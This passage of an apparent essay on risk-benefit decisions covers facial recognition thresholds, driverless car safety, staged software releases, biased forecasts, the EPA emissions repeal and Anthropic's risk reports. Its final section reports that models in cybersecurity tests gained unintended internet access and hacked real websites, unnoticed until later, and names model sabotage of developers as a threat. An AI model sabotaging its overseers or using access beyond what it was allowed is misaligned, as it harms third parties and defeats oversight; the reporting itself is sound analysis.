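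At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead, but the figure does not show how many of those leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. Either most of the lost leads were false, or real images from security cameras are much harder to match than the test photographs. To justify the lower threshold, the police needed to know what share of the extra leads were correct. If following a false lead is a ninth as bad as missing a true one, that share had to be at least 10%.

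The Home Office says in its defence that a trained operator and an investigator check every match before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey. The checks would reduce the harm from a false positive and so justify a lower threshold, but only if officers carry them out. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and that some checked too little before acting, according to Bot Mutiny.

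### One threshold or equal error rates

The case for a single threshold is that it minimises total harm and treats people with the same probability of guilt alike. But it can still give groups very different error rates, even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In an invented example, an insurer investigates claims that are more than 50% likely to be fraudulent, and receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups:

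| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated 60% | 200 (120 fraudulent) | 600 (360 fraudulent) |
| Claims rated 10% | 800 (80 fraudulent) | 400 (40 fraudulent) |
| Honest claimants investigated | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

An honest person in group B is four times as likely to be investigated. To bring that rate down to 10%, the insurer would have to ignore 450 of the 600 suspicious claims from group B, chosen at random. This would spare 180 honest people but miss 270 more frauds, raising the share of fraud missed in group B to 78%. If the two errors are equally bad, the change would do more harm than good. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if fraud is more common in one group and a flag is equally reliable in both, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same rates of both kinds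 of error in the two groups.

People who want equal error rates can reply that the probabilities may be unfair. If the insurer has investigated group B more often, it will have found more fraud there, and software trained on those records will rate the group as riskier than it is. Honest people in group B are also harmed repeatedly, like the residents of a district that gets every new incinerator. A utilitarian can count the resentment this causes as part of the harm of a false positive, which raises the threshold for everyone in the group. Someone who objects to the unfairness itself will want a limit on the gap in error rates, even if that limit increases total harm.

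The argument for equal rates is stronger in facial recognition, because the gap there comes from the software's difficulty with some faces and not from anything those people did. Minimising the total harm from errors would also narrow the gap. Suppose the police search for 1,000 Black women, half of whom are in the database. By the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 7 correct matches and prevent about 43 false ones. For 1,000 white women, it would lose 9 correct matches and prevent at most one false one. If the two errors are equally bad, the police should raise the threshold for Black women and keep it at 0.80 for white women, because a given similarity score is weaker evidence of a match for Black women.

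A threshold that differed by race would require officers to guess the ethnicity of a stranger in a blurred photograph, and it could itself be unlawful. A single threshold of 0.85 would avoid both problems but lose 1.6% of correct matches, at least with clear images. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, and the Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

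## Releasing now, waiting or releasing in stages

The police forces that used biased facial recognition could also have stopped using it until the replacement was ready. That would have spared innocent people from false matches, but some criminals would have stayed free for longer. Waiting harms people too, although they are usually harder to identify than the people harmed by a product.

### When waiting is worth it

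The value of waiting depends on what people will learn in the meantime, whether that could change their decision, and whether they could reverse an early release. In an invented example, human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, and driverless cars could replace all of those drivers. There is an 80% chance that the cars would cause 50 deaths a year, and a 20% chance that they have a hidden flaw and would cause 200. A year of testing, or a year of use, would show whether the cars have the flaw.

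| Policy | Expected deaths, year 1 | Expected deaths, years 2–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Release now, with no way back | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 100 | 540 | 640 |
| Release now, withdraw the cars if they are flawed | 80 | 540 | 620 |

If the city can't reverse the release, waiting saves 160 lives. If it can, releasing now is slightly better than testing first, because the city learns the same thing while most likely already benefiting from safer cars. This depends on how quickly the flaw shows up in use. If it takes two years, the two policies tie, and if it takes longer, testing first is better.

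If even the flawed cars would cause only 90 deaths a year, the city would release the cars whatever the test showed. Testing first would then result in 42 more deaths and bring no benefit.

Withdrawing a product stops further harm but does not undo harm already done, and some releases can't be withdrawn at all. A company can replace faulty pump software, but it can't recover medical records it has published. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that expected value overstates the worth of an irreversible decision when better information will come later, because acting now gives up the chance to use that information.

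### Two calculations from the early days of driverless cars

In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to do this. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

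A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as deadly as human drivers. Only a large fleet in daily use could cover that distance, so a regulator who required this proof before release would never get it.

A year later, RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios. In some, driverless cars went on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and in others only when they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than early release, and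 in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Early release did well partly because the study assumed that cars would improve faster once they were on the road. RAND describes the rates of adoption and improvement as assumptions that the user supplies, not predictions of the model. The study therefore shows what follows from a range of assumptions without establishing which are true.

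The result could reverse if early crashes turned the public against the technology. About 37,000 people a year were then dying on American roads. Cars that were 10% safer and drove 10% of the miles would have saved about 370 of them. Cars that were 90% safer and drove half the miles would have saved about 16,650. A backlash that delayed the better cars by one year would therefore have cancelled 45 years of the early benefit. Such a backlash was a reasonable worry. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023.

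### The record so far

Both calculations are now history. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its figures imply these numbers of crashes, compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
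| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports required by federal law and publishes the data so that others can check it. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds that a person would typically report to the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

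People don't report many of their crashes, and the two studies dealt with this differently. Waymo assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human injury figures accordingly. Without this correction, the 82% falls only to about 74%. Teoh and colleagues, who carried out the IIHS study, instead read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

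The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out another possible bias, that driverless cars often travel empty and so have fewer occupants to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, and a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

The choice of baseline could matter more. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, but many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver. Waymo says there is no public data for comparing its cars with those taxis. In a partial check using insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

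It is also unclear how far the record applies to the cars now on the road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few for each version to make a reliable comparison. That is true, but the 82% is therefore an average over many versions and not a measurement of the latest one.

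The evidence on injuries is therefore strong, at least for city streets. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to compare them. At the national rate from 2016, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. At least one person has died in a crash with a driverless Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of one in September 2025 and landed in the path of another car. Even if that were the only death, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would do at least that well about one time in five. (The national rate includes motorways and country roads, so this is only a rough guide.)

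The 95% fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, because many of the same kinds of crash cause deaths. But this inference depends on driverless cars having roughly the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers. A rare fault that usually kills would make the ratio higher for driverless cars, and it might not have appeared yet.

### The California freeway ban

Waymo's figures cover only surface streets. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The state called the operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar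 Prieto, 2026).

Waymo also issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault that a software update had already fixed. The other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

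The ban may cause more deaths than it prevents if Waymo's cars are otherwise safer on freeways than the drivers who replace them. Suppose the cars would drive a million freeway miles a week, a figure invented for this estimate. Human drivers would cause about 0.26 deaths over six months of that driving. If Waymo's cars are 80% safer outside construction zones, the ban would cause about 0.21 additional deaths. At the recent rate, the cars would also enter about 50 closed lanes, so the ban saves lives overall if more than about one in 240 of these incidents would kill someone. Nobody knows whether that many would, because eleven harmless incidents are compatible with up to 24% of such incidents being fatal.

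California's decision looks reasonable on this evidence. The state can lift the ban at any time, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which will give both sides information that could change the decision. The people most at risk are road workers, who get little from the service. The case for a ban would be much weaker on city streets, where the evidence of fewer injuries is strong and a ban would put far more people back in human-driven cars.

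### Deaths of a new kind

Driverless cars prevent many familiar crashes but also cause some that a human driver would be unlikely to. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV that steered around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The next month, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Nobody died in either case, but an incident like these will probably kill someone eventually.

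For a utilitarian, a death caused by confused software counts the same as a death caused by a drunk driver. Rawls's objection to adding up harms and benefits across people applies here, because the people the cars kill are not the people they save. The best reply is that nobody knows in advance who will be in which group. Waymo's figures show fewer injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as overall, so nearly everyone on those streets can expect to be safer. Road workers near freeways may be an exception, and if so, a lower average risk for everyone else does not answer their objection.

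Even when a product does enough good on average to justify releasing it, its makers should fix the faults they know about. American regulators count about 290 people, many of them children, killed by airbags inflating in slow crashes between 1990 and 2008. Airbags saved far more people, so withdrawing them would have been a mistake. But manufacturers could make them less forceful, and nearly all the deaths were in cars built before they did.

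A better reason to worry about new kinds of failure is that they can happen to many cars at once. A drunk driver endangers the people on one road, but in April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. It is hard to estimate the chance of such a widespread failure from millions of uneventful miles, because the miles are not independent trials when every car runs the same software.

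Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains, in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers. Reimer may be right about what the public will tolerate, but a strict standard also causes harm when it delays safer cars. By Waymo's figures, about 20 more crashes with a serious injury or death occur for every 100 million miles that people drive instead of its cars.

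### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Waymo did this city by city. Its cars covered 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. By then it was also operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a small update to Windows computers running its software. It did not release the update in stages, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. One insurance firm estimated that the largest American companies directly lost $5.4 billion.

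According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The mismatch had existed for months, but earlier updates never used the last value. A faulty checking tool then approved the new update. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent updates of this kind to everyone at once because they protected against new attacks.

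CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand, which took days. If the company had started with 1% of computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The hour would also have left the other 99% exposed to new attacks for longer. If one update in 10,000 is as bad as this one, sending an update to everyone at once has an expected cost of about $540,000. Waiting an hour avoids nearly all of that, so it is worth it unless the weaker protection costs customers more than the wait saves, which is unlikely for most updates but possible during a major attack. After the crash, CrowdStrike began to release these updates in stages too.

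### What a small trial misses

A first stage would have caught CrowdStrike's fault because the fault crashed computers almost immediately. Rare faults are much harder to catch. Suppose the infusion pump company tries its patch on 5% of its 10,000 pumps for a month, which covers about 42,000 infusions. The chance that the trial shows a fault is 1 minus the chance that all 42,000 infusions go well.

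| How often the fault occurs | Chance that the trial shows it |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 infusions | Almost 100% |
| Once in 10,000 | 98% |
| Once in 100,000 | 34% |
| Once in a million | 4% |

The trial would probably miss the new fault that the programmers feared, because it would cause only one overdose in 100,000 infusions. Meanwhile, the old fault would remain in the other 95% of pumps. The next table compares four plans, using the 2% chance of a new fault from the original example. It assumes that the company stops a trial after one overdose and then has a fault-free version ready, and that a fault the trial misses stays in all the pumps for three months.

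| Plan | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Release to all pumps at once | 0.050 |
| Try on 5% of pumps for a month, then release to all | 0.113 |
| Try on 50% of pumps for a month, then release to all | 0.051 |
| Test for six months without releasing | 0.500 |

The small trial more than doubles the expected deaths compared with an immediate release. It is the better choice of the two only if the chance of a new fault is above about 10%. A trial on half the pumps does much better because it has a 98% chance of revealing the fault and gets the patch to more patients sooner. To guard against a gross error, the company could start with 5% of pumps for a day, which would almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once in 100 infusions, and then move straight to half.

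A trial of any size can also miss harms that take longer than a month to appear or that arise only in conditions the first users never encounter. For example, Waymo's cars had driven on city streets for years but were still not prepared for closed freeway lanes.

Much of the benefit of a trial comes from monitoring the pumps closely. If the company could monitor all 10,000 pumps as closely as the trial pumps, it would almost certainly see the new fault within a month of a full release. The expected number of deaths would then be about 0.017, lower than under any plan in the table. But hospitals would have to report overdoses promptly and suspect the pump, even when a nurse seems to have made a mistake.

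## How organisations bias the numbers and how juries react to them

The pump company's programmers put the chance that their own patch was faulty at 2%. People who estimate the risks of their own work often gain from a favourable number, which can help them get an approval, a budget or an earlier release. There is good evidence that their overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out over many decisions, as random errors roughly would.

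### Forecasts that err in one direction

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the statistician Dirk Bester compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects:

| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual benefit ÷ forecast | Share of the promised benefit-cost ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Railways | 1.40 | 0.66 | 47% |
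| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 77% |
| Average of eight types | 1.43 | 0.83 | 58% |

The last column divides the benefit figure by the cost figure. The result is approximate because many projects had data on only one of the two. By these figures, a railway that planners expect to return £2 for every £1 spent will typically return about 94p.

In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported a different pattern in 1,471 IT projects. The average overrun was only 27%, but one project in six went over budget by an average of 200%, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. A manager has a 40% chance of running five such projects without a large overrun, and may then find it hard to believe that the sixth could cost three times its budget.

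Construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's earlier samples were unrepresentative and that he exaggerated overruns by measuring them from an early budget instead of the signed contract. But the early budget is the right starting point for judging cost-benefit analysis, because officials rely on it when they decide whether to build.

The economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that honest forecasts can produce the same pattern. Suppose nine projects would each cost £100 million. Engineers estimate three of them at £80 million, three at £100 million and three at £120 million. A council that can afford three picks those with the lowest estimates, and all three run 25% over budget.

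Selection of this kind probably explains part of the record, but not all of it. Martin Wachs, a transport planning expert, reported in 1990 that planners, engineers and economists had repeatedly told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Whatever the cause, people who approve projects should expect them to turn out worse than forecast.

Eliasson also defended cost-benefit analysis itself. In 2016 he and Disa Asplund simulated Swedish and Norwegian transport plans with large errors in the estimates, and found that choosing projects by this method still lost surprisingly little of the possible benefit. This is a good argument against abandoning the method, but errors that favour one type of project do more damage than random ones. If planners overstate the value of railways more than that of roads, officials will build the wrong projects as well as overpaying for them.

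### The repeal of American vehicle emission standards

An analyst can also get a favourable result by choosing the assumptions. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised savings of over $1.3 trillion by 2055, including more than $2,400 per vehicle. FactCheck.org pointed out in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that the $1.3 trillion covers only the cost of cleaner vehicles and their charging equipment, and leaves out what drivers would have saved on fuel and maintenance.

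EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency's full analysis, does subtract these savings. It gives eight results:

| Fuel prices | Fuel savings counted | Net gain from repeal, 3% discount rate | Net gain from repeal, 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | All | −$180 billion | +$89 billion |
| Main forecast | First 2.5 years | +$790 billion | +$600 billion |
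| Low oil price | All | +$250 billion | +$320 billion |
| Low oil price | First 2.5 years | +$920 billion | +$680 billion |

None of the eight includes any harm from climate change or air pollution.

The result depends most on how many years of fuel savings the agency counts. Suppose a more efficient car would save its owner $1,000 in fuel, but buyers will pay only $230 extra for it. If they are overlooking the savings, each of them loses $770 when the car disappears from the market. If the car has drawbacks, such as slow charging, that they would pay $770 to avoid, they lose nothing. In the rows that count only 2.5 years of savings, the agency assumed that drawbacks explain the whole $770 gap.

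EPA has a case for including the assumption that only 2.5 years of fuel savings count. In studies of car sales, the main estimates of how much of their future fuel costs buyers take into account range from 16% to 101%. If buyers already take all of these costs into account, a rule requiring more efficient cars brings them little private benefit. Carmakers have long told the agency that buyers will pay for two or three years of fuel savings. The Biden administration's 2024 analysis counted all the fuel savings as a gain. EPA presents the two methods as the ends of a range and acknowledges that counting only 2.5 years probably understates the cost of repeal.

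But the range is skewed towards a low net benefit from efficient cars. The agency tested a low oil price but not a high one, although the government forecasters it relied on had published both. It also seems to have counted some costs twice. Its estimate of the cost of efficient cars already includes the expense of keeping their performance unchanged, yet the 2.5-year method assumes that buyers also lose performance or other features.

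A dozen economists corrected the analysis in the journal *Science* in September 2026. *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports that their corrections turn the projected net benefit into a net loss of $670 billion. According to *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (AgriNews, 2026), an Associated Press report, the corrections came to $1.5 trillion and concerned fuel savings, the price of technology and mileage. Counting all the fuel savings moves the result by $970 billion on the agency's own figures, so that one assumption probably accounts for about two thirds of the correction.

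The agency told the Associated Press that it stands by its analysis, which used "established models and updated assumptions" to reflect changes since 2024 in fuel-price forecasts and demand for electric cars. Antonio Bento, one of the economists, replied in effect that the case for repeal fails even without counting environmental harm.

That last claim is less certain than the $670 billion figure suggests. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, directly estimates how much buyers dislike the cars that the standards would have brought. It puts this cost at $114 billion, about 17% of the $665 billion produced by the 2.5-year method. By the agency's totals in the first two rows of the table, repeal breaks even at a 3% discount rate if drawbacks account for about 19% of the uncounted fuel savings. Because 17% is so close to 19%,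 private gains and losses nearly cancel out unless the agency's other inputs are also wrong.

The institute's own model even shows a private gain from repeal of almost $700 billion before environmental harm, since manufacturers gain $864 billion and consumers lose $170 billion. Climate damage of $1.4 trillion turns this into a loss of $710 billion. That is close to the figure in *Science*, but the two teams reached their totals in different ways, so the match is weak confirmation.

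The case against repeal is therefore much stronger when the analysis includes environmental harm. Counting deaths from air pollution would strengthen it further. FactCheck.org cites an estimate by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, of up to 58,000 additional early deaths by 2055. At $14.2 million each, 58,000 deaths would come to about $820 billion before discounting.

Over the past two decades, US administrations have produced cost-benefit analyses to support both tightening and loosening vehicle emissions standards. The *Science* paper *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback* attributes the contradictions between these analyses to "selective assumptions" rather than changing evidence.

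### Viscusi's mock jurors

People outside an organisation know that it can choose its numbers, and juries can punish it for making the calculation at all. Viscusi (2000) tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about deaths caused by a car's electrical system. The carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $400 per car, but had decided against it. Courts had already awarded $800,000 to each victim's family. Participants then said whether they would add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, and, if so, how much.

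Two years later he published a follow-up with another 206 people. The table shows the main results from both studies:

| What the company had done | Share in favour of punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per death, the sum courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per death, the road-safety regulator's value | About the same | $10 million |
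| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The change cost $4 million per death prevented, so a company that used the regulator's $3 million was right, by the regulator's own method, to reject it. Jurors nevertheless punished that company most harshly. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it, and that jurors felt they had to exceed it to make the company care more about safety.

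Viscusi also attributed the results to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it was easier to foresee than it was. MacCoun objected in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the experiment could not show this. Every participant knew about the deaths, and Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. The versions differed in the company's reasons for not spending the money. Participants may instead have thought that rejecting a safety measure after putting a price on the deaths was more blameworthy than never having considered them.

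This matters for policy because Viscusi wanted to reduce juries' role in setting punitive damages. Giving the decision to judges might help if jurors misjudge probability, although MacCoun cites studies in which judges showed hindsight bias too. That change is harder to justify if jurors disagree with economists about what deserves punishment.

### The incentive not to know

The experiment's figures show how a company might learn from such verdicts not to analyse risks. Suppose each of the ten deaths leads to a trial with an 85% chance of the median award. With $800,000 in compensation per death, a company that did no analysis would pay about $16.5 million in total, and one that used the regulator's value would pay $93 million. The safety change costs $40 million, so it would save money for the company that did the analysis, but the company that did none would spend less by leaving the fault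 in.

Viscusi argues in his 2015 article that this incentive contributed to General Motors' slow response to its faulty ignition switch. In the 1970s and 1980s, American carmakers had studied the costs and benefits of safety measures, and juries had punished them for it. GM later told staff to keep words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" out of their reports. Employees described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. The 315-page report GM commissioned on the switch mentions no study of its risks.

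A cost-benefit study of a better switch could have been short. In 2005 an engineering manager estimated its price at 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for machinery. Even for all 2.2 million cars in the first recalls, the total would have been about $2.4 million. If preventing a death is valued at $9.1 million, the change was worth making if it prevented a little over a quarter of one death.

The argument is plausible, but Viscusi acknowledges that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused GM's habits. GM's investigators also found a simpler reason for the delay. Engineers had classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience, partly because they did not realise that the airbags would fail when the switch moved. Fear of juries did not cause that misunderstanding, although a proper risk analysis might have exposed it.

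### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what he calls taboo trade-offs, in which someone trades something people hold sacred, such as a life, for money. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the hospital's other needs. Even when he chose to save the boy, they thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, but they thought better of him for taking a long time when he had to choose between two sick children.

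Tetlock also found that people objected less to a cost-benefit decision when officials described it in vague moral language. An organisation that wants to avoid outrage can therefore use such language to hide its cost-benefit calculation.

### Whether the reaction is a mistake

The public reaction is partly justified. Jurors cannot check a company's probabilities, and past forecasts give them good reason to expect optimistic ones. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM to six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. A judge later reduced the amount. The jury had seen a 1973 memo in which GM valued a death at $200,000, the same figure as in Ford's memo, and the prevention of fuel fires at about $2.20 per new car. According to the victims' lawyers, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that the change was worth $77 per car if a more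 realistic value of life is used. The jurors had no sensible basis for the size of the award, which they related to GM's profits and advertising budget, but they were right that the company had set too low a value on lives.

In the experiment, even the company that followed the regulator used a value that would be too low by today's standards. Its $4 million per death prevented is about $7.5 million in current money, roughly half the transport department's current value of a statistical life.

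Anchoring explains better than distrust why the award rose when the company used the government's figure, since that figure is harder to manipulate than one the company chose itself. To the extent that anchoring raised the award, the jurors made a mistake. But distrust fits the most lenient result well, because an organisation is easier to believe if its calculations sometimes lead it to spend money. Participants were less severe when they learned that the company's analyses had also led it to reinforce doors and add stability controls.

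The taboo against pricing lives is harder to defend in the hospital experiment, because a hospital that never compares a transplant with other uses of $1 million may let more patients die. A rule utilitarian could still see some value in the taboo, because managers who are comfortable pricing lives may start pricing them too low. The taboo does the most harm when it leads organisations to stop calculating or to keep the calculation secret.

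### Remedies

Planners can correct optimistic forecasts with reference-class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of their own. British guidance from 2004, based on Flyvbjerg's data, had rail planners add 40% to their budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. The method works best when there are many similar projects. Adding the average overrun of 27% to every IT budget would be too much for most projects and far too little for one in six. Planners who know that someone will add 40% can also submit a lower estimate, so the organisation has to keep comparing their original estimates with the outcomes.

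Publishing a range of results helps only if the range extends in both directions and officials quote it honestly. The EPA's table included a $180 billion loss, but the agency's administrator announced savings of $1.3 trillion.

Outside review has to come early enough to change the decision, and a reviewer who can require an answer at that stage is more useful than a better-qualified one who publishes afterwards. Several of the economists who criticised the repeal had sent the agency their objections in September 2025. The agency revised parts of its analysis but kept the 2.5-year method. By the time the *Science* paper appeared, the standards had been gone for almost seven months.

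For companies, Viscusi proposes a "safe harbor". If a carmaker followed federal procedures and used the transport department's value of a statistical life, injured people's lawyers could not introduce its analysis at trial, but the company could use it as a defence. The company would lose this protection if its analysis had favoured a safety measure and it had left the measure out. The safe harbor would remove much of the incentive to avoid analysing risks. However, because companies would still estimate the number of accidents and the cost of preventing them, it would also protect analyses that use the correct value of life but are too optimistic about everything else. Viscusi also suggests that companies could file their analyses with the department for approval, which would partly solve this problem if the department had the staff and data to check them.

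Organisations can also set the decision rule before they see the results. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies declare a proposed change to an AI agent (software that acts on their behalf) and the rule for approving it before they use past records to estimate its effects. This makes it harder to move a limit after an unwelcome result.

It is less useful when officials already know which assumption produces which answer, as they did with fuel savings. The rule then has to apply to later decisions too, including those that go the other way. The EPA would have had to value a gallon of saved fuel the same way in 2024, when it tightened the standards, and in 2026, when it repealed them.

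## Published risk-benefit judgements on frontier AI models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a rule for its own decisions in 2023 and has revised it eight times. The rule covers harms as large as human extinction, whose probability nobody can estimate by counting past cases. The current version also requires Anthropic to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits of its models justify these risks.

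### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and one of its aims is that the benefits of Anthropic's models to the world exceed their costs. Every three to six months the company must publish a Risk Report with these parts:

- Threat models, which are specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
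- The absolute risk from each threat that remains after safeguards.
- An assessment of the overall risk.
- A "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

The policy does not require a probability for any threat or a value for any benefit, and it does not specify by how much the benefits must exceed the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision.

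Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule, which committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now presents its most ambitious safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Anthropic justifies giving up the commitment by citing a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party separately can leave everyone worse off. It argues that if it stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, so it based its decision on a forecast.

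The remaining commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards. Neither commitment covers the case that motivated the change, a close race against at least one careless competitor.

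### What the two Risk Reports conclude

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. The second, the August *Risk Report* (2026), rates two of the three threats in this table higher. The August ratings cited here come from a detailed account by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages its developer's work | Very low but not negligible | Low |
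| AI automates research and progress becomes too fast to manage | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Someone uses a model to make chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known types, low with substantial uncertainty for new ones | Low but not negligible |

Anthropic attributes the higher sabotage rating to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. Because Anthropic missed this at the time, thezvi doubts its argument that it would notice a model behaving dangerously.

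Anthropic also later changed its February rating from very low to low. Its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A mistake like this can make a rating wrong even if the reasoning behind it is sound.

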